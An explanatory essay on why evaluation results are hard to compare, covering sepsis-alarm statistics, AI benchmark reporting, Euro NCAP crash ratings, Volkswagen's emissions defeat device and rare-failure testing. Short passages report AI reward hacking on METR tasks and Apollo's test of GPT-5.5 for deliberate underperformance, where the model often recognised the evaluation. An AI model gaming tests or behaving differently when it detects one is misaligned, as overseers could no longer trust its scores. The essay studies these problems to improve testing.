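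Traceability means an unbroken chain of comparisons between a result and the reference. Doctors often measure blood lactate when they suspect sepsis. A hospital's analyser gives a trustworthy lactate value if the hospital calibrated it with a material of known concentration and the supplier had checked that material against a national or international standard. MLO's *Metrological traceability of test results* (2017), an article in a trade magazine for medical laboratories, explains that clinical results need such a chain to be comparable across time, instruments and laboratories.

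Laboratories also check each other through proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. A laboratory whose result is far from the others' has probably made an error that it could not have found alone.

Sepsis detection has no standard equivalent to the metre. The closest thing to a reference material would be a set of patient records for which a panel of doctors had agreed who had sepsis and when it began. Two testing organisations could then run the same alarm on those records. If one reported 0.89 and the other 0.82, the difference would come from the testing, so a gap of 0.07 between two alarms tested by different organisations would mean very little. The records would still be a weaker standard than a metre bar, because makers can tune an alarm to records they have seen.

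*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology and produces largely incomparable results. Perrier notes that metrology's methods do not transfer easily to AI, because qualities such as robustness have no agreed unit and the systems change with further training. The paper outlines a research programme rather than a working method. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drafted by Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Luke Ong and colleagues, also describes the measurement of AI risk as an important open area, and adds that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

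### The same alarm at two hospitals

Hospitals care about the share of an alarm's alerts that are correct, because staff stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. This share depends on the hospital as well as on the alarm. Suppose Alarm A catches 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). Two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

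| | Hospital where 10% have sepsis | Hospital where 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

In general, if p is the proportion of patients with sepsis, the share of correct alarms is

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

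Suppose Alarm B has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 95%, so it gives half as many false alarms as Alarm A on the same patients. If its maker tests it at the hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, 25% of its alarms will be correct. A buyer who compares that 25% with Alarm A's 47% from the other hospital will choose Alarm A, the worse product.

Makers could remedy this by publishing sensitivity and specificity, so that each hospital can put its own proportion of sepsis cases into the formula. This helps only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same across hospitals, and Wong and colleagues' results show that they may not. With sensitivity fixed at 60%, specificity was 83% at the University of Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, at 1.8% of the patients in the analysis. Using Michigan's sensitivity and specificity,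 MetroHealth would have expected about 6% of its alarms to be correct, but the actual share was 20%. The formula corrects only for how common sepsis is, not for the difference in specificity. Each health system had tuned the alarm to its own past patients, so that difference may come partly from the tuning and partly from the patients.

### Testing both alarms on the same cases

Chance can also produce a difference between two results. Suppose Alarm A classifies 940 of 1,000 patients correctly and Alarm B classifies 950 of another 1,000 correctly, so that they score 94% and 95%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

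√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0102.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is 2 percentage points. Alarm B's estimated lead is 1 point, so the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point lead for Alarm B to a 1-point lead for Alarm A.

The tester can often narrow that interval by running both alarms on the same 1,000 patients. Some patients are easy for any alarm and others are hard, and using the same patients for both alarms largely cancels the effect of which patients happened to be sampled. Only the patients on whom exactly one alarm is right affect the comparison. If Alarm B alone is right about b patients and Alarm A alone is right about c, B's lead is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of patients.

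| Patients on whom only one alarm is right | Only B right | Only A right | B's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 57 | 47 | 1 ± 2.0 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 1 ± 1.4 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 1 ± 0.9 |

The two alarms score 94% and 95% in every row. The top row shows what to expect if their mistakes were unrelated, in which case testing both on the same patients gains nothing. In the bottom row, the alarms mostly fail on the same patients, and the interval just excludes zero. A tester using separate patients would need about 5,200 for each alarm to get an interval that narrow.

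Published scores often lack any interval. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends one for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The guide bases this on the overlap between the two models' intervals, which is a reasonable warning sign but doesn't test whether the models differ. In the bottom row of the table, the alarms' intervals of 92.5% to 95.5% and 93.6% to 96.4% overlap heavily, yet comparing the alarms on the same patients still gives some evidence that Alarm B is better. Publishing the result for each case, with patients' identities removed, would let others make this comparison.

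These intervals account only for chance differences in which patients were sampled, not for wrong diagnoses in the records or a poor choice of measure. Accuracy, for example, is a poor measure when only 2% of patients have sepsis, because an alarm that never goes off would be correct for 98% of them and score higher than both products.

### Epic's alarm after the 2021 study

The Michigan study of Epic's original sepsis alarm found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. The two evaluations used different ways of identifying sepsis and timing the predictions, so the gap does not measure how much worse the alarm was in Michigan than at Epic's test sites. The study did establish whether the alarm gave a useful warning before staff had noticed the sepsis, which was the question that mattered to a hospital.

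More outside tests followed. Tuttle and colleagues report that AUROCs for the original alarm ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Research teams used different definitions and methods, so this range reflects differences between studies as well as between hospitals. Wong and colleagues list several possible reasons for the original alarm's poor results, including its use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alarm that relies on these orders may give the doctor little new information.

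Epic's 2022 revision uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic's figures for it were 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with Epic staff in February 2025 as their source for these. Their own study of 227,091 hospital visits found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the outside results were about as good as Epic's or better.

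The study's comparison of the two versions also met most of the conditions for comparability. After each health system switched to the revised alarm, the original kept running silently, and both scored the same patients every 15 minutes. The researchers used one definition of sepsis and one scoring method. With each version set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of the revised alarm's positives were correct, compared with 7–14% of the original's.

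The original alarm's AUROC still varied from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, although the method was now the same everywhere. Much of the disagreement between earlier studies may therefore reflect real differences in how well the alarm worked for different hospitals' patients.

The hospitals had retrained the revised version on local data, whereas the original was a fixed formula, so the study compares the products as hospitals used them and does not isolate the effect of the new statistical method. On Epic's recommendation, the study also excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The exclusion was fair to both versions of Epic's alarm, but a competitor tested with those patients included would have faced a different task.

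### What AI developers publish

The maker of a sepsis alarm also has to choose a general-purpose model to put inside it, and developers' published results are an obvious place to look. Most of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

The conditions of a test can change while its name stays the same, as with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it three tools, including one for planning. It tested Claude 4 on all 500 tasks, without the planning tool and with reasoning (the working that a model writes out before it answers) switched off. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, then tested Opus 4.7 with reasoning at the maximum and averaged five. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks and averaged four trials,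 and later concluded that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured programming ability.

Averaging more trials makes a score steadier but gives no systematic advantage, while leaving out tasks can give one. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477-task subset would score between 76% and 81% on the full 500, depending on the missing 23, and developers often advertise leads smaller than that range. Switching on reasoning or adding a tool changes the system being tested.

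Companies can reasonably argue for testing their models with their own tools, because they train the models to work with those tools. Forcing every model to use the same tools could hide a difference that customers would notice. Accountants object to uniformity for the same reason. A developer could report one score with common tools and another with its own. The first would help a product maker that plans to build its own software around the model, and the second would help a customer who plans to buy the developer's whole package.

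The same problems appear across the industry. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the answer is. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outside evaluators' entries contained 17% of them on average. The database draws partly on public leaderboards, so these figures may count a setting as missing when a company mentioned it only in the text of a report.

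For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. This disagreement is less firmly established than the lack of second results, because the 181 cases are a small and probably unusual group and the 5% cut-off makes no allowance for chance, which could easily produce such a gap on a benchmark of 100 questions.

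Developers also choose different benchmarks to publicise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers disagreed about what the same benchmark measured. Just over half of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of programming, while others listed it under headings such as reasoning or cost-efficiency. The study left out the longer technical reports that often accompany a release, so it shows what developers advertise rather than everything they test.

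### What reporting standards can repair

Several groups have proposed standard formats for reporting evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) contains a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. It covers details such as the exact model version, the safety filters active during the test, the scoring method, the uncertainty, and how well human experts do on the same questions.

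Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write the checklist, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to reports from the spring of 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part, and none met the other seven. No report fully described how the testers had tried to draw out the model's best performance, or stated concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Developers could fix much of this by copying each other, since each report included useful details the others lacked. The companies' safety teams had a chance to dispute the assessments before publication. Reports may have improved since then.

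Reed and colleagues examined a result that shows why the format of a test matters. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had tested both models the same way, but its version of the test may have been too easy to distinguish them. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at a potentially dangerous skill.

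Evaluation Cards, software by Reuel and colleagues, collects results from existing sources and shows readers which details are missing and where testers disagree, without asking developers to fill in another form. In a separate project with a similar name, *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary sheet for each model. When they filled one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, six of the model's 11 capability scores had no stated measure, and there were no safety results to enter.

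Good reporting lets readers see when two results are not comparable and sometimes correct for the difference. A hospital that knows a sepsis alarm's sensitivity, its specificity and the proportion of test patients with sepsis can at least work out why one maker's share of correct alarms looks so high. FASB similarly holds that disclosure in company accounts can partly make up for a lack of comparability.

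However, describing two different tests perfectly does not make their results comparable. If Epic's original information sheet had explained its timing rule in detail, readers would have known to distrust its accuracy figure, but someone would still have had to run the alarm again to get a better one. A reporting standard also cannot establish that the test was good or that the report is true. Checking whether the report is true takes an audit, and McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations.

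A last, practical limitation is that a developer can document a benchmark score flawlessly even if some of the benchmark's official answers are wrong. Baack and colleagues cite a July 2025 review of Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark of expert-level questions. The review found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in that year's release announcements came after the review. Stricter testing rules would address more of these problems than reporting rules, but the AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming.

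### Would a fixed safety threshold be enough?

A regulator might avoid comparing products by setting a threshold. For example, it could require every sepsis alarm to have a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 90%. Each product then passes or fails on its own, so the regulator doesn't need to rank them, and makers have less reason to pursue tiny advantages over competitors. This is a sensible way to keep dangerous products off the market.

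Regulators need comparable results even when they set a fixed threshold, because they have to compare each product with it. If makers may choose the patients or the scoring method, they in effect face different thresholds. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on the virology test. Both o1 and o3 would have needed them in the format that OpenAI used, but neither would have in the harder format. The regulator also has to account for uncertainty. An alarm that catches 83 of 100 sepsis cases appears to meet a requirement of 80% sensitivity, but its true sensitivity could easily be below 80%. The number of cases needed to settle the matter depends on how rare and how serious the failure is.

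The threshold should also reflect how well existing alternatives perform. A requirement to catch 80% of cases is reasonable if existing alarms or attentive nurses catch about that many, but too lax if they catch 95%. Setting the threshold therefore requires measuring the alternatives in the same way as the new product.

Even when a regulator's threshold is well chosen, a hospital can't tell from approval alone which of two systems performs better. Suppose two sepsis alarms are approved. Alarm A only just passes, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, while Alarm B achieves 90% and 95%. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis, Alarm A misses 20 cases and gives 90 false alarms, while Alarm B misses 10 and gives 45. A hospital that sees only the approvals could buy Alarm A, even though it misses twice as many cases.

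## Common tests and systems built to pass them

The most direct way to compare two sepsis alarms is for one body to run the same test on both and publish the results. Neither maker could then choose its own patients or its own definition of sepsis. European car buyers have had a service like this since the 1990s. The car industry also has a well-documented case of a product designed to cheat a common test.

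### How Euro NCAP rates cars

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) is a voluntary, not-for-profit programme founded in 1996, according to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?*. It has laboratories crash new cars and test their safety technology, then publishes a rating of up to five stars. When the programme started, manufacturers complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it within months.

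Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the tests into four stages: safe driving (features such as monitoring for distracted drivers), crash avoidance (automatic braking and steering), crash protection (the crash itself) and post-crash safety (rescue). Under the full rules, a car needs at least 80% in every stage for five stars and 70% in every stage for four, so a high average cannot make up for one poor stage. A car that scores 95% in three stages and 65% in crash avoidance has a weighted average of 89%, but it can get at most four stars, and only by borrowing five points from a neighbouring stage, as the rules allow.

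The same car could get five stars in 2026, because Euro NCAP set that year's crash-avoidance threshold at 70% to give makers time to adapt. Five stars in 2026 is therefore a weaker achievement than five stars in 2028. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), the tests stay the same for three years, and a rating expires after the rest of its three-year period plus two more. Every 12 months the maker must confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would not have lowered the result much. Otherwise, Euro NCAP suspends the rating.

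Euro NCAP revises its tests because cars and their hazards change. Euro NCAP (2025) describes the 2026 revision as the largest since 2009. Among other changes, the revision responds to drivers' complaints about intrusive warnings and requires electric door handles to work after a crash so that rescuers can get in.

### Do more stars mean fewer injuries?

A common test is useful only if its results predict what happens outside the laboratory. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, compared Euro NCAP ratings with Swedish records of more than 200,000 two-car crashes. The risk of a fatal injury was 40% (±16 points) lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of a serious or fatal injury was 22% lower. An earlier study by Lie and Tingvall (2002) found that, in collisions between cars, those with three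 or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating, but it found no significant difference in crashes with minor injuries.

Lie and Tingvall also warned that the link might be weaker for individual models, so the ratings may be less useful to a buyer choosing between two cars than to a government trying to improve the whole fleet. *An evaluation of the EuroNCAP crash test safety ratings* (2007) compared Euro NCAP's scores for separate parts of the body with injuries in British crashes, and found a significant link only for the pelvis, thigh and knee in frontal impacts. This is a good reason not to rely on the detailed scores, but it does not refute the Swedish results, which concern overall star ratings.

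All three studies looked at injuries in crashes that had already happened, so a buyer cannot use them to judge whether a high score for crash avoidance means fewer crashes. Crash avoidance is the part of the rating that depends most on software.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

US regulators used to measure a car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, with its wheels turning on rollers. The car had to follow a fixed speed profile, which in the main urban test lasted 1,877 seconds and covered 11.04 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that regulators standardised and published these conditions so that independent testers could run the test fairly. Because the conditions were public, manufacturers also knew exactly what the test involved.

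Volkswagen's engine software was designed to detect the emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, the software monitored inputs including steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had run and air pressure. When these matched the test, the car ran its full emission controls. Otherwise the software reduced them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had such software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint that, with full controls in normal use, Volkswagen's soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, when the rules required 120,000.

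The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable instruments. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, so ordinary driving alone did not explain the other two cars' results.

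The road test showed that something was wrong, but finding the cause required examining the software. Contag and colleagues later analysed 926 versions of the engine software, partly using technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online, and found a potential cheating device in 406 of them. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. In AI auditing terms, the laboratory and road tests were both black-box, though only the road test revealed the fraud, and the software analysis relied on access to the internals.

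A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such devices. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, on top of civil settlements. In Europe, new models have had to pass an on-road emissions test as well as an improved laboratory test since September 2017 (European Commission, 2017). The Commission had set up a working group on road testing in January 2011, more than four years before the scandal broke.

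DieselNet's *EU* credits the road test with greatly improving diesel cars' compliance under most driving conditions. But a valid trip must last 90 to 120 minutes and mix city, country and motorway driving in set proportions, so a maker could still tune a car for such trips.

### Cars tuned to the crash tests

Manufacturers can design systems to do well on a test without breaking the law. Adriano Palao, Euro NCAP's technical manager, told Auto Express that "there is a formula to get five stars" and that some makers had tuned their systems to the tests at the expense of performance on real roads. He said others design thoroughly for real conditions (*Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*).

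*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes how small changes to a test scenario could impair automatic braking. Some cars that scored well in the standard test braked much less effectively when researchers added traffic cones beside the road, parked a car nearby or partly hid the pedestrian. A score from a single fixed scenario could not distinguish these cars from ones that would brake reliably in traffic.

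Euro NCAP addresses this by testing across a range of conditions. Its test of how a car responds when the vehicle in front brakes suddenly used to consist of four cases, all at one combination of speeds and one point of impact. The 2026 version has eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact. For some variations, such as a small change in the other vehicle's speed or direction, the maker must predict how its car will perform, and Euro NCAP then checks the prediction with randomly selected tests. The maker knows the range of possible tests but not which ones Euro NCAP will run.

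Carmakers still have a strong incentive to tune for the standard conditions. In most of the crash-avoidance stage, about 80% of the points come from the standard range, 10% from more extreme conditions and 10% from the added variations. A car with full marks in the standard range and no other points could therefore clear the 70% threshold for five stars in 2026. For rain, glare and similar conditions, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the makers' own data, although it can check some of these conditions on the track.

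In Smy's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, described a future in which testers may choose any speed and configuration within a stated range. Euro NCAP already tests cars' speed-limit warnings on the road, and each car must cover at least 2,000 km, according to What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*. Road tests of other driver-assistance systems should follow in 2029.

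### Leaked questions and selected scores

AI benchmarks are easier to tune for than crash tests, because a model can memorise the answers. Test questions can leak into training data, which is called contamination and can happen without any intent to cheat. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists contamination among the recurring problems it found. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a model with web access can also look up the answers during the test.

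The effect on a score is simple to estimate. Suppose a system would get a share a of fresh cases right, but a share f of the test cases has leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score will be

f + (1 − f) × a.

If Alarm B classifies 80% of new patient records correctly but its maker trained it on a fifth of the test records, it will get that fifth right and 80% of the rest, for a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 84%. Nobody could tell from the score alone that four of those points came from training on test records.

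Developers can also inflate a score without any leak by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model to a leaderboard with 1,000 questions, and each has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.3 points (one standard error). If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 82% on average, two points above a competitor that submits one equally good model. A leaderboard can prevent this by publishing every submission, or by testing the winner again on new questions, where its score will on average fall back to 80%.

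High stakes encourage developers to build systems to pass common tests. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. That spending was legitimate, but a hospital might not be able to afford the same performance.

Sometimes the model itself finds a way to get credit without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR measures how long a task a model can complete at a given reliability, based on the time the task takes a human. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the model's successes and threw out those that exploited shortcuts.

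### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the emissions test, but a general-purpose model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data contains many examples of tests.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. According to OpenAI, the model scored between 99.6% and 100%, so there was little sign that it held back. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), compared with 0% of samples without the incentive to underperform.

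Volkswagen's cars detected the test and changed their behaviour. Apollo found frequent signs of detection in GPT-5.5 but no matching change in behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in a similar situation that it took to be real. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it. Evaluators who are given only the model's answers lack even this evidence, so they need some grey-box access to check for test recognition.

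A sepsis alarm that uses a simple statistical formula gives the same score to the same patient data in a test and on the ward. An alarm that contains a general-purpose model might respond differently to tidy test records than to notes written in a hurry on a night shift, whether or not it had recognised a test.

### Secret, varied and real-world tests

OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. Keeping questions private protects a test against leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to find bad questions. Reviewers could find the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. A testing body can reduce this problem by letting independent experts review its questions in confidence and by publishing questions when it retires them. It also has to keep the questions from the developer during the test, for instance with the secure enclaves that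 Google used in its pilot.

Using new test cases each time is a better defence against tuning. A tester could publish the rule for selecting patient records, such as adults admitted through the emergency department in the past month, and draw a new random sample for every alarm. A maker could still optimise its product for that group, but that would mostly mean making the alarm better at detecting sepsis in them. However, one alarm may by chance be tested on harder cases than another, unless the tester runs competing alarms on the same new sample.

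Tests in real settings are harder for a system to recognise or memorise. A hospital can run an alarm on live records without showing anyone its alerts, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's. Results from real settings are less repeatable than those from a laboratory. Euro NCAP uses steering robots to put every car through the same manoeuvre, and that control isn't possible on a city street. Using both kinds of test, as Europe does for car emissions, gives a comparable result and a way to check whether it holds outside the laboratory.

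Monitoring in use avoids the difference between test and use, and it can catch failures that no tester thought to look for. It also has the most serious disadvantage, because it detects a dangerous alarm only after the alarm has failed patients. Comparing makers is difficult too, since their customers treat different patients and keep different records. Monitoring is therefore best used to check the common test, not replace it. Someone should investigate if an alarm's results in hospitals are much worse than its test score, as on-road emissions were for two of the ICCT's three cars.

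### What government institutes have agreed

Government AI institutes are well suited to run a common test for AI. Nine countries and the European Union have worked together since November 2024 in the network whose guide recommends intervals for test scores. In the network's first joint exercise, members all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent statements and its performance in several languages.

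According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members had agreed by the end of 2025 that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report enough detail for others to repeat it, check samples of the model's work for faults, and state the uncertainty. The members also want tests in more than one language, because safeguards may work differently in different languages.

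These principles would improve most test reports, but they fall well short of a shared protocol. Members had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models. The second question matters most to hospitals, because they buy whole systems. The account also gives no figures for how closely members' results matched when they tested the same model, so a difference between scores from London and Singapore could still come from the testers.

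### Comparing scores from old and new tests

Makers can learn to game a fixed test, but if the test keeps changing, this year's scores are hard to compare with last year's. For software, testers can often solve this simply by retesting old products, as METR did when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to different testing software. Retesting an old AI model requires only computing time, provided that its developer still makes it available, whereas a crash test destroys the car.

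When the old product is no longer available for comparison, testers usually keep some questions from the old test in the new one. Suppose a tester examined Alarm A in 2026 and Alarm B in 2028, and the 2028 test had 800 new patient records and 200 from 2026. Alarm A judged 80% of the shared records correctly. Alarm B judged 84% of the shared records and 74% of the new ones correctly. Alarm B's overall score was only 76%, but its result on the shared records suggests that it is the better alarm and that the new records are harder.

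A common statistical model, the Rasch model, turns this into an estimate of what Alarm A would have scored on the new records. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the system's ability minus the difficulty of the case. If one treats all the shared records as equally difficult, and does the same for the new ones, the calculation has two steps:

1. On the shared records, Alarm B's lead in ability is ln(0.84/0.16) − ln(0.80/0.20), or about 0.27.
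2. On the new records, Alarm B's log-odds are ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Alarm A's should be 0.27 lower, at about 0.77, which corresponds to 68% correct.

The tester can now compare 74% with an estimated 68%. The estimate depends on the link, though, and 200 shared records make that link weak. If the two alarms' mistakes are unrelated, the 95% interval for Alarm B's 4-point lead on those records is about 7.5 points either way, so Alarm A could still be the better alarm. With 2,000 shared records, the margin would shrink to about 2.4 points. Errors also build up when a tester links 2026 to 2028, 2028 to 2030 and so on.

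The shared records are also the most likely to leak, because they stay in use longest. If a fifth of them had leaked to the maker of Alarm B, an alarm no better than Alarm A would score 84% on them. To limit the damage, the tester can keep the shared records secret and replace some of them in each new version, so that consecutive tests overlap but no record stays in use for long. The tester can also check whether one maker's alarm does unexpectedly well on the shared records compared with the new ones, which would suggest a leak.

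## How much testing a claim about rare failures needs

If a sepsis alarm misses one case in five, testing it on a few hundred patients will reveal the problem. Other failures are so rare that a tester may never see one, yet a single one can kill. For example, software that recommends drug doses might very occasionally recommend a lethal one. Its maker might say that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions and that it never happened in testing. Whether the test result supports the claimed rate depends on how many decisions the maker tested.

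Let p be the chance of a lethal recommendation in any one decision. If the decisions are independent, the chance that n of them all turn out well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failure-free decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 failure-free decisions.

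If one failure occurs during the test, the total required rises to about 47,000 decisions. Software that meets the limit can still be unlikely to pass. If it only just meets the limit, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 decisions without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000.

Pieces Technologies, whose accuracy figures the Texas attorney general disputed, advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000. Supporting that figure would take about 300,000 cases with no severe hallucination, and someone would have to check each one against a patient's record. At five minutes per case, the checking would take 25,000 hours.

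The requirement for civil aircraft is far stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted figure as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, so the limit is less extreme than it sounds. But by the rule of three, demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

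Comparing two products costs more than checking one against a limit. Suppose one dosing product fails in 1 in 10,000 decisions and its rival in 2 in 10,000. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of finding one where none exists, needs this many cases for each product:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 235,000.

The 235,000 cases are nearly eight times as many as in the clean run, even though one product fails twice as often as the other. On average, they produce only about 24 failures from the first product and 47 from the second. With smaller counts, chance could easily hide the difference. Running both products on the same cases helps only if they tend to fail on the same ones.

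### The 1993 argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways around this testing requirement and rejected them all. They first considered testing many copies at once. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before one failed.

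Engineers can also estimate reliability by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take over 300,000 years of testing.

When separate teams write three versions of a program and a majority vote decides the output, reliability depends on how often the versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures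 than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence at very low failure rates. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester who ran them for 100 years would probably never see it. AI models trained on much the same data are probably even more likely to share mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. Repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if engineers built a system that met the aviation requirement, nobody would know until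 it had been in use for a very long time.

This argument does not rule out all measurement of software reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore also warns that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A hospital supplier can feasibly record 30,000 failure-free decisions, but not 3 billion failure-free hours.

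### What the calculation assumes

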